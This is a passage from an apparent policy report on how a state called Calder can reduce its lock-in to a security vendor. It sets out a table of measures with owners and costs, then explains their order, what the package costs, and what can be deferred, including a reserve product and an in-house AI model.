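|---|---|---|
| A way to release critical machines without the vendor's console | CISO and agency heads | Staff time |
| A separate copy of the logs | CIO | $200,000 |
| Two analysts with protected posts | Legislature | $240,000 |
| A live exit drill | CISO, with the state auditor choosing the machines | $60,000 |
| Contract terms for export, rollback and a year's handover | Procurement officer | Staff time, and perhaps a slightly higher price |
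| Work on each renewal 18 months before the contract ends | Procurement officer | Staff time |

Releasing critical machines comes first because a delay can kill people. It also requires a list of those machines, which Calder never made. The logs come next, since the state cannot recreate records it failed to keep. The analysts cost the most, but without them nobody could run the drill, read the logs or use the rights in the contract. The drill then gives the legislature some evidence that the spending is achieving something. Starting the renewal early gives rivals time to prepare a serious bid.

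The package would pay for itself if it prevented a quarter of the $2 million price rise that Calder accepted in year seven. A state with a quarter of Calder's computers would have to spend more than a quarter as much, because it would still need at least two people to cover holidays and resignations. Four such states could share a team and take turns with the drills.

A permanent reserve product would let Calder leave its vendor faster, but it would cost about $180,000 more a year. The state can add one later, once a drill has shown which product works on its machines. Calder can also wait to run its own advanced AI model. If its analysts can sort the most urgent alerts by hand for a few weeks, the state can manage without a model while it looks for another.
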